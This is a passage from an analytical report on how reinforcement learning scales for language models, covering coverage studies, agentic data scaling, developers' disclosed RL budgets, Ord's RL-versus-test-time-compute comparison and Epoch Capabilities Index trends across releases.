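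Because a model with hundreds of attempts may simply guess the right answer, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25, and the RL version for 23 of 25. The researchers saw the same pattern on programming tests, where lucky guesses rarely pass. Unlike RL, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions extended coverage.

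*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. On a problem that the base model rarely solves, training may settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a correct attempt. The loss should therefore fall on problems at the edge of the model's ability, since the model often gets easy problems right from the start and could never solve the impossible ones.

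The best-known reply came from Liu and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), who reported that much longer RL training broadened coverage, mainly where the base model's coverage started low. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found a broadly similar pattern. Maths-only RL cut Qwen's coverage of AIME 2024 at 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%, but raised its coverage of BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes, from 34% to 51%.

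The AIME changes are too small to support much of a conclusion. The drop came from two of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. But some changes on other tests were too large to be chance. The base Qwen model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after RL on maths and programming, it never solved that problem because every program it wrote ran too slowly. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma went from no successes to 749 after training only on maths.

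That may not be a new ability, though it looks like one. The researchers treat solving a problem as choosing a strategy and then executing it. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL can raise or lower coverage just by changing how often the model chooses each strategy. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 0.3%. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of the RL model's solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model would never use it.

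Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, approached the dispute through single-attempt scores, which are what developers usually report. Yang compared 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the reasoning models they started from. Each model made eight attempts per physics or maths problem, with a limit on tokens. Yang split each gain into three parts:

- Finishing is answering before the tokens run out.
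- Reliability is being right more often once finished.
- Reach is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus problems where the reverse happened.

Sixteen of the models were trained from starting models that already finished nearly all their answers within the token limit used in training. In physics, these 16 gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. The other four, whose starting models often ran out of tokens, gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any test set.

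Yang also rechecked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem, and 5 held up. Of the 121 cases from the main comparison, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts, 22 did not recur when the models answered again, and 9 were due to the format of the answer. The remaining 3 held up, as did 2 of the other 23 cases.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of *ProRL*. At its own training limit, the later version ProRL v2's entire physics gain came from finishing, and across the 20 models, longer training had almost no link to greater reach. However, the definition of reach is strict. If it also includes problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish, ProRL v2's reach rises to 6.7 points.

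RL can solve a wider range of problems if the model first learns from a few of a teacher's solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models of 7 or 8 billion weights in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found the problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied RL. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Since the teacher supplied the missing steps, this supports the view that RL is better at consolidating an approach than at finding one.

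On easy puzzles in the chess experiments, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. In the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed during RL, and spending compute on more pre-training often raised that share more than spending the same compute on RL.

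On balance, RL that rewards only the final result seems mainly to improve reliability, and occasionally to make a very rare success common. The evidence comes from models of at most 32 billion weights, trained mostly on maths, so it does not show what frontier developers achieve with far more RL on more varied tasks. It also does not imply that gains must soon run out. The Qwen base model could solve 90% of AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts, while the better of its RL versions solved 44% on a single attempt, which leaves plenty of room for improvement without any new ability.

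### How the supply of data limits the curve

The results of RL also depend on what the model trains on, especially for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of training data. An environment is the setting the agent works in, including the tools, the responses to the agent's actions, and the check on results. A task is a particular goal. A trajectory is one attempt at a task in an environment.

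They varied the amount of each kind of data in turn and fitted a power law:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so it falls as the agent improves. D is the number of environments, tasks, or attempts at each task in each environment. L∞ is the loss that remains however much D grows, and K sets the scale. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. For an 8-billion-weight model that fixes faults in real software projects, the exponents were as follows (the last column is calculated from them):

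| What grows | Exponent α | Reducible loss removed by each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.39 | 24% |
| Tasks | 0.24 | 15% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.10 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of work. He and colleagues kept the number of attempts and updates constant when they added environments or tasks, so more training does not explain the order. Only the runs with more attempts per task used more training data overall, and they gained the least.

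He and colleagues argue that a new environment makes the agent cope with unfamiliar tools, situations and feedback. Another attempt at a familiar task, they say, mostly refines the estimate of which attempts were better than average, and that estimate is good enough after a few attempts. They also found that the gains from adding environments and adding tasks depend on each other. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement.

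Most of the benefit came from environments that were new in substance. With the total held at 64 environments, replacing 64 variants of one software project with 8 variants of each of 8 projects raised success on projects absent from training from 18.0% to 26.1%. The exponent was 0.44 for environments new in substance, 0.28 for variants with different tools or checks (close to the figure for tasks), and 0.07 for variants that differed only in content, such as the starting state.

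Variety in the training problems matters more when the test differs from the training. Tan and colleagues found that a model can reuse maths problems up to 25 times with little loss in performance, but they tested it on more problems of the same kind, whereas the software agents had to work on unfamiliar projects.

From their fits to runs with 4- and 8-billion-weight models, He and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget four times larger for a 14-billion-weight model in maths and programming. They predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the result was 51.3%. Spending nearly the whole budget on repeated attempts gave 42.9%. This is only one forecast in one domain, but like Tan and colleagues' forecast, it predicts a larger model's result from smaller ones.

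Whether adding environments is the best use of money depends on their price. In these experiments, a synthetic environment cost about $4.10, a task $0.18 and an attempt $0.02. He and colleagues estimate that a genuinely new environment is the best purchase if it costs less than roughly $40, but a real software project with working tests may well cost more. Synthetic data helps only up to a point. Performance fell 5% below training on real data alone when there were about nine synthetic environments for each real one, or only 1.4 synthetic attempts for each real one. A developer's curve may therefore flatten because good new environments have become hard to get, even though RL would still work on them.

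### When a plateau marks a limit of the method

The most direct way to find the cause of a plateau is to change one ingredient and see whether the plateau moves, which it often does. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) trained a very weak model with 0.5 billion weights on probability and combinatorics. The model solved 5.8% of new problems from the same collection after training on one worked solution for each of 32,000 problems, followed by RL with the ScaleRL recipe. It solved 14.2% when a similar number of solutions covered only 4,700 problems and training included more RL attempts where progress stalled. The low score therefore came from the recipe and the arrangement of the data. But the improvement did not extend to a general reasoning test, where the new approach scored 6.8% and some of the alternatives did better.

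A training run may be able to yield a better model than any version saved during it. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined, without further training, the weights of two versions saved at different points of a finished run. The combined model scored 54.2% on AIME 2024, against 50.8% for the best of 19 saved versions. That is only four more correct answers out of 120, but the combined model also beat both sources on eight other maths tests.

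Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can show whether the base model is what limits the score. After maths-only RL, the Qwen model scored 33.1% on AIME 2024, while the same base model reached 63.0% after fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions written by a larger model. The base model was therefore capable of much higher scores than it reached in 200 steps of RL. However, fine-tuning lowered the tool-use score from 30.9% to 4.1%.

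RL has its own limit because a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. More attempts help, but a problem ten times less likely to be solved needs ten times as many for one success. Eventually, providing worked examples, easier related problems or a better base model is more efficient than adding attempts.

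Coverage can therefore help to diagnose a plateau. If the model occasionally solves many of the problems it usually fails, the plateau probably reflects the recipe, the data or too little training. If it never solves them in many attempts, and new training problems and different recipes do not help, RL on that base model has probably reached its practical limit. By this test, Qwen's maths-only run was not close to that limit on AIME 2024. At step 200 it solved about a third of the problems on a single attempt and 83% within 1,024 attempts.

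## What developers have disclosed about scaling reinforcement learning

The open experiments are much smaller than the RL runs behind frontier models, so evidence about those runs has to come from the companies that conduct them. A few have published curves or budgets, mostly in product announcements. All of these curves show scores rising with more RL, but they are hard to compare because each omits different information from its axes.

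### The published curves and budgets

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two plots of accuracy on AIME, the competition maths exam, one against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. Neither had numbers on its horizontal axis. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a later version with relative numbers, which shows that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase. Readers can use these numbers to measure the slope of each line, but not to calculate the cost of a given increase in compute. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* argued that the two axes probably cover very different absolute amounts, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but not on each answer.

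When it announced o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported another tenfold increase in both RL compute and test-time reasoning, with clear gains. A plot from the launch video, which Ord also reproduces, joins o1's training to o3's. AIME accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, an average of 15 to 16 points per tenfold increase. The last tenfold increase came from o3. However, o3 also learned to use tools during RL, so the two finished models differed in more than compute.

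xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) described RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times the compute of earlier RL runs. Its plot shows accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against an axis labelled only "Compute". Two other things changed at the same time. New infrastructure and algorithms made training six times more compute-efficient, and the training data spread from mostly maths and programming to many more fields.

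xAI's claims at the Grok 4 launch are hard to reconcile. According to R&D World, Elon Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but the launch chart suggested that Grok 4's RL compute only about equalled its pre-training compute. If pre-training stayed the same size, total training compute no more than doubled, and the tenfold increase must refer to RL alone. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba also said the cluster provided ten times more RL compute than any rival model had received. Outsiders cannot check this while rivals keep their figures private.

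DeepSeek has published more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company made by applying RL directly to its base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The paper plots accuracy against steps. Later steps used more compute because the model's attempts grew longer during training, so the plot understates the compute needed for the later gains.

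R1-Zero's accuracy also jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens. A curve fitted to the earlier steps could not have predicted this, because the jump came from a change to a training setting.

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. That percentage is based on the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), whose figures imply about 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training for the base model. It measures chip time, which may differ from the share of calculations because chips often do fewer calculations per hour when they generate text than when they pre-train. It also excludes the further stages that produced the finished R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives R1's training cost as $294,000, or about 5% of the roughly $6 million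 already spent on the base model.

By December 2025, post-training had grown relative to pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost and that performance rose consistently as the RL budget grew over the preceding months. DeepSeek expects further gains from more compute. But it also improved its data and methods during those months, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the gain came from compute alone.

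Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) makes the most explicit claim of predictability, reporting "smooth, predictable gains" from RL. On the training problems, single-attempt accuracy and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts both rose log-linearly. Accuracy also rose smoothly on held-out tasks. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its reasoning. Sixteen attempts is a weak test of that conclusion, because Yue and colleagues found that base models often overtook their RL versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts. A smooth curve is also weaker evidence of predictability than a forecast made in advance and then checked.

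Meta measured compute in training steps, which is a poor unit because the compute used per step can vary. Meta penalised long reasoning during training and reported that, on some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. The compute per step therefore probably rose, fell and rose again.

Even a properly labelled axis of total compute would not show how each run divided that compute, so two runs with the same total may be quite different experiments. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides an RL budget into generating attempts, updating the weights and running the model that scores the answers. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts or updates. Wilhelm recommends that developers publish this breakdown along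 with the total.

### Why the first increases were nearly free

RL started from a very small base, which allowed developers to multiply it many times without spending much more in total. Suppose that pre-training takes 100 units of compute and RL grows tenfold from one model to the next:

| RL compute | Total compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
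| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

On a log-linear curve, each of the three steps adds the same number of points, but the steps require 9, 90 and 900 additional units. The first adds little to the total budget, while the third makes the training run more than five times as large. RL can grow from a negligible share of training to a large one only once.

If RL makes up a share s of total training compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 1 + 9s. The published budgets can go straight into this formula:

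| Model | RL compared with pre-training | Growth in total compute from ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75% | 1.3 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | roughly equal | 5.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | more than 10% | at least 1.8 times |

Some developers used up the room to scale RL cheaply before others. xAI had apparently done so months before DeepSeek reported a share of just over a tenth. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the point where RL compute matches pre-training compute, but were probably close.

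After the expansion, RL compute can still grow as fast as the whole training budget. If that budget grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. OpenAI released o1-preview and o3 seven months apart. If the log-linear curve stayed the same, gains from extra RL compute would therefore arrive at about 40% of the earlier pace, which would be a marked slowdown but not a plateau.

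In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best model size increased with the total budget, while the ideal share for RL rose only slowly. If frontier models behave similarly, this suggests that developers should expand pre-training and RL together once RL has reached a reasonable share.

The table of imaginary budgets also assumes that pre-training always uses 100 units of compute. Meta reports that its new pre-training method reaches the capability of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. A developer with such an improvement could move 90 of the 100 units to RL without changing the total or the quality of the base model, though this could also happen only occasionally.

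### Ord's comparison of RL with longer reasoning

Ord starts by comparing the slopes of the two o1 plots. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised AIME accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, whereas a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is 30 points per tenfold increase in test-time compute and about 16 per tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord rounds this to a rule that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute for the same gain. By this rule, 10 times more RL compute gives the same gain as about 3 times more test-time compute, and 10,000 times more RL compute gives the same gain as 100 times more test-time compute.

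Later charts seem consistent with the rule. At equal accuracy, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, as the rule predicts for ten times more RL. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on two other tests. Ord takes this to fit another tenfold increase in RL, but he infers that increase from the rule, not from a disclosed figure, so the second comparison doesn't test the rule independently.

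The 30-point slope for test-time compute is common but not universal. Ord finds nearly the same slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Other combinations of model, test and method level off below 80% or have a different, often worse, slope.

How a model uses extra compute when answering matters a great deal, and repeated attempts need not raise scores at the same rate as longer reasoning. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The gains were only 5 or 6 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, perhaps partly because o1 had less room left to improve.

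DeepSeek's results provide a rough check of Ord's figure on another company's models. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale with a weaker length penalty than the standard V3.2. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, Speciale scored 84.5% using an average of 45,000 tokens, while the standard version scored 78.3% using 27,000. That is equivalent to 28 points per tenfold increase in tokens, close to Ord's figure. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the equivalent is only 9 points. The comparison is imperfect because Speciale trained only on reasoning data and received extra training in mathematical proof. Scores also depend a lot on factors other than token count. On Humanity's Last Exam, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.7% using 15,000 tokens, while Speciale scored 30.6% using 35,000.

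Ord further argues that RL's main benefit has been to make long reasoning worthwhile. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 used about as many tokens as its non-reasoning predecessor, it did only slightly better. Most of its advantage appeared when it reasoned for about 30 times as long. But dividing the credit between the training and the extra tokens is a bit arbitrary, since the predecessor could not make good use of such long reasoning and the gain therefore required both.

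One proposed reason for RL's inefficiency is that the model learns little from each attempt. In pre-training it learns from every token, but in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. This ratio doesn't measure usefulness, however, and one bit about whether a proof works may be far more useful to a developer than one bit about which word comes next on a web page.

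Ord claims that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. Each of the early GPT steps used about 100 times more pre-training compute, and earlier research suggests that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Ord takes RL to need twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute, which turns 1,000 into 1,000,000. The direction of the argument is more reliable than the number, because small errors in these steps can change the result greatly. If RL needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude instead of twice as many, the required increase would be about 32,000 times.

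### When more RL is still worth buying

A developer pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, so the slopes alone don't determine which kind of compute is the better purchase. Ord's rule implies that ten times more RL compute lets a model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, which saves two thirds of the compute spent on answering.

In the imaginary budget, raising RL from 10 to 100 units takes 90 more units of compute. This saves more compute than it uses if answering would otherwise take more than 135 units over the model's lifetime. The next step, to 1,000, takes another 900 units, and the threshold rises to 1,350. Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second is met only if answering would otherwise take almost seven times the compute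 of the whole previous training run. A company whose models are used very heavily could therefore rationally keep expanding RL after a company with few customers had stopped.

Better recipes also weaken the case for a hard limit. On a log-linear curve that adds 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, the sixfold efficiency gain that xAI reports would add about 12 points with no extra compute. The precision fix in the ScaleRL experiments raised the ceiling of the recipe it was first tested on, which more compute could not have done. Developers can't count on repeating such improvements, but a forecast that assumed none would have been wrong so far.

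Training in richer environments is another reply to Ord, whose RL slopes come from a single maths exam. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on about 85,000 agent tasks, including 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments that an AI agent built. The agent wrote each task and a program to check the answer, then gradually made the task harder. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which excluded tasks that RL could learn nothing from. On a sample of 50 tasks, DeepSeek's previous experimental model solved 12% and the best closed models solved at most 62%.

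This shows that a developer can generate many hard, checkable tasks, though they may not be as varied as the work customers want done. Meta has taken a similar approach. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's statement that its August 2026 model had significantly more training compute for coding and more diverse environments. Like xAI, Meta made both changes at once, so we can't tell which one caused the improvement.

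Training later models on reasoning that earlier ones produced has the largest effect on how training compute is counted. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on reasoning from its R1 series, and all of V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the RL used to train the R1 models. For V3.2, DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists in six fields, including maths and programming, then trained one general model on their output. The general model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap.

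DeepSeek again trained a specialist for each field for its V4 models in 2026, then merged them through on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains that the merged model writes its own responses to the training prompts, and training corrects them. The model learns from its own attempts, as in RL, but can receive guidance throughout a response instead of a single score at the end.

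Distillation of this kind lets developers carry gains from RL over to a new model instead of repeating all the training. If a successor can start near the point where its predecessor finished, the compute for its own RL goes toward new gains. Going beyond the best existing teacher still takes additional compute, so distillation helps most with catching up and with combining skills. It also makes published figures for RL's share of compute hard to interpret, because a small final run may depend on many compute-intensive earlier ones.

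### Whether the plots support a general law

The company plots are good evidence that RL kept working as compute grew by several orders of magnitude, but much weaker evidence for a particular slope. Ord's figure for RL comes from one developer's results on one exam, and rivals having models of similar quality shows only that they are not obviously doing much better. Companies also choose what to publish, and a launch video is unlikely to include a run that became unstable or levelled off early, as several runs in the open experiments did.

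The frontier curves also have a different shape from the controlled ones. At the steepness Khatri and colleagues measured in their long runs, a model needs roughly 10 to 14 times more compute to go from 10% to 90% of its possible gain. OpenAI's combined line for o1 and o3 keeps rising over a 10,000-fold range of compute. One possible explanation is that OpenAI changed the training problems or the recipe along the way, so the line joins several S-shaped curves that would each have flattened on their own. Another is that its training problems covered a much wider range of difficulty. The published plots don't contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

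A developer can extend the long line by buying more chips if the line comes from a fixed recipe. Forecasting that it will continue is harder if it comes from a series of improvements, because that assumes researchers will keep finding new ones at the same rate. To show which is the case, a developer would have to publish the absolute compute, the dates on which it changed the data or method, the runs that failed, and a forecast made before the run finished. Until then, "about 16 points per tenfold increase" is a fair summary of how OpenAI's models improved on AIME, but only a rough guide to how other models would improve or how scores on other benchmarks would change.

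## Capability indexes across successive releases

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many companies' releases over several years, whereas developers' own plots cover one company's models on one or two tests. The best models gained about 14 points a year on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, more than twice the earlier rate, so yearly gains on this scale were not shrinking. The index provides much weaker evidence about why the pace changed.

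### How the index compares models that took different tests

Developers rarely run a new model on the tests of three years ago, and the models of three years ago would score near zero on today's tests. Epoch AI gets around this with an idea from chess, where puzzles can have ratings as well as players. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve links them:

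expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

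| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI's index can compare models that have no test in common. For example, a model tested only on WeirdML that scored 59% and a model tested only on ARC-AGI that scored 72% would both be rated about 150, although in practice Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. Results from other models that took both tests put the two tests' difficulties on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the full set of results.

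On this curve, a given gain in ECI points multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor wherever a model starts, but the factor differs between benchmarks. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by about 3 on WeirdML, which would raise a score of 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI and 75% on WeirdML. The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rate of 14 points a year therefore means little by itself, but it can be compared with a rate of 6 points a year on the same scale.

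The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if scores rise linearly over time, that trend comes from the test results rather than from an assumption about progress.

The newest models have the least settled scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by late October. By November, GPT-6 Astra stood at 169. Part of the change may come from a new statistical method that Epoch AI introduced in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

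Revisions can change the order of models. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points, but in the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 led by a quarter of a point. Such changes weaken comparisons between neighbouring models more than they weaken evidence of a trend over two years.

The new method's formula cannot use perfect scores, so the method counts 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. It could do so because, on ARC-AGI's curve, an expected score of 99% corresponds to an ability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to an ability 33 points above it. A model's other results limit the effect, but the strongest models also have the most perfect scores.

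### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, its own index of several maths benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smoothly accelerating curves, the most extreme of which was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

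A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so the researchers tested the curves on data not used to fit them. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its error on later models, then added the next model and repeated the process. Their main measure was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

Progress clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, and the pair of separate lines fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weaker evidence that it did so in a single step from one steady rate to another.

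WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on work under such tight limits. The result is only weak evidence against the claim that reasoning models sped up progress on everything at once, because the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

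The three positive results also overlap, so they amount to fewer than three independent confirmations. Both the maths index and the ECI include competition maths and FrontierMath, and all three measures rely heavily on maths and programming.

The researchers constrained all five smooth curves to accelerate or, at the limit, stay straight, so only the bent line and the pair of lines could have revealed a slowdown. The study was a fair test of whether progress had sped up since 2023, but it was not designed to detect a gradual slowdown.

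In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models that had set a new ECI record for their group on release. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. When o1-mini and o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was already nearly 5 points higher, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

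In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the acceleration began on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, became available. It estimated the rate at 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before o1-preview's release.

The early date probably comes from the shape of the fitted curve. The December analysis used one continuous line with a single kink, so if scores really do jump, the line has to start climbing before the jump to reach the higher level. This can move the kink months earlier. In the September figures, the steep line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the shallow one in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. One would therefore expect a kink in the spring of 2024 even if nothing unusual happened then.

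The December analysis also starts earlier, in December 2021, whereas the September one starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The best score rose by almost 15 points in the first few months of the longer period, which probably helps explain the higher early rate of 8.3. Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, but found that its conclusions did not change much without them. Starting with GPT-4 also introduces a bias, because that model was unusually far ahead. It led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months. Starting from such a strong model makes the early trend less steep and the later acceleration look larger.

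The 14-point line has described progress on the index well since 2024, but nobody could have drawn it that summer. The non-reasoning line, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, nearly 19 points below the best model then available. Progress was steady within each period, but a forecaster would have missed the change from one period to the next.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The trend line combines several companies' models, but the table covers only OpenAI's main series, using the September 2026 scores. The last two columns are calculated from the scores and release dates.

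| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain | Gain as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | −0.4 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | 3.7 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.5 | 3.2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | 2.2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 2.4 | 11 |

The series gained 11.1 points in 11 months, or about 12 points a year. Gains between individual releases are a poor guide to this trend. Progress seemed to stop with GPT-5.1, then to speed up sharply with GPT-5.2 four weeks later. The 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 158.7 to 164.4, so the uncertainty in its score is about as large as the gain from one release to the next.

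Gains across Anthropic's Claude Opus releases were just as uneven. Opus 4.6 scored 5.0 points higher than Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier, but Opus 4.7 added only 0.9 points ten weeks later. Opus 5 scored 3.9 points higher than Opus 4.8, released eight weeks earlier. From Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026, scores rose by an average of almost 16 points a year.

OpenAI's 12 points a year may look like a slowdown from the frontier's 14, but the uncertainty in GPT-5.6 Sol's score alone allows any rate from 9.5 to 15.7. The two lines also measure different things. The frontier line takes whichever model holds the record, and five of its 13 models are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which cost more and use more test-time compute. (Google's "Pro" models are simply its main models.)

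The advantage of OpenAI's Pro versions over the ordinary models grew with time. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, but the difference was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the record rose 16.5 points a year, while the ordinary models' scores rose 12.2. If the next-best models replace the five Pro versions as record-holders, the frontier line since September 2024 rises about 13.2 points a year instead of 14.2. Customers paid for part of that one-point difference through the price of each answer.

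A change in the number of releases could also distort the frontier line, since a company that tests more models has more chances to get a high score by luck. In the April study, Epoch AI checked for this by repeating the analysis with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also filled in the days between releases, so that months with many releases would not count for more than months with few. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

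These releases also allow a rough test of whether gains shrank once developers had used up the cheapest increases in RL compute. Disclosed budgets suggest that any such slowdown would have begun around the second half of 2025, at least for some developers. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, a period covering most of the first year of reasoning models, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The comparison depends on the starting point. o1 gained 6 points on o1-mini in three months, so starting from o1 would make the first period slower than the second. Neither starting point shows diminishing returns per year, though improvements elsewhere could have made up for a falling return on RL compute.

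### A summer without a new record

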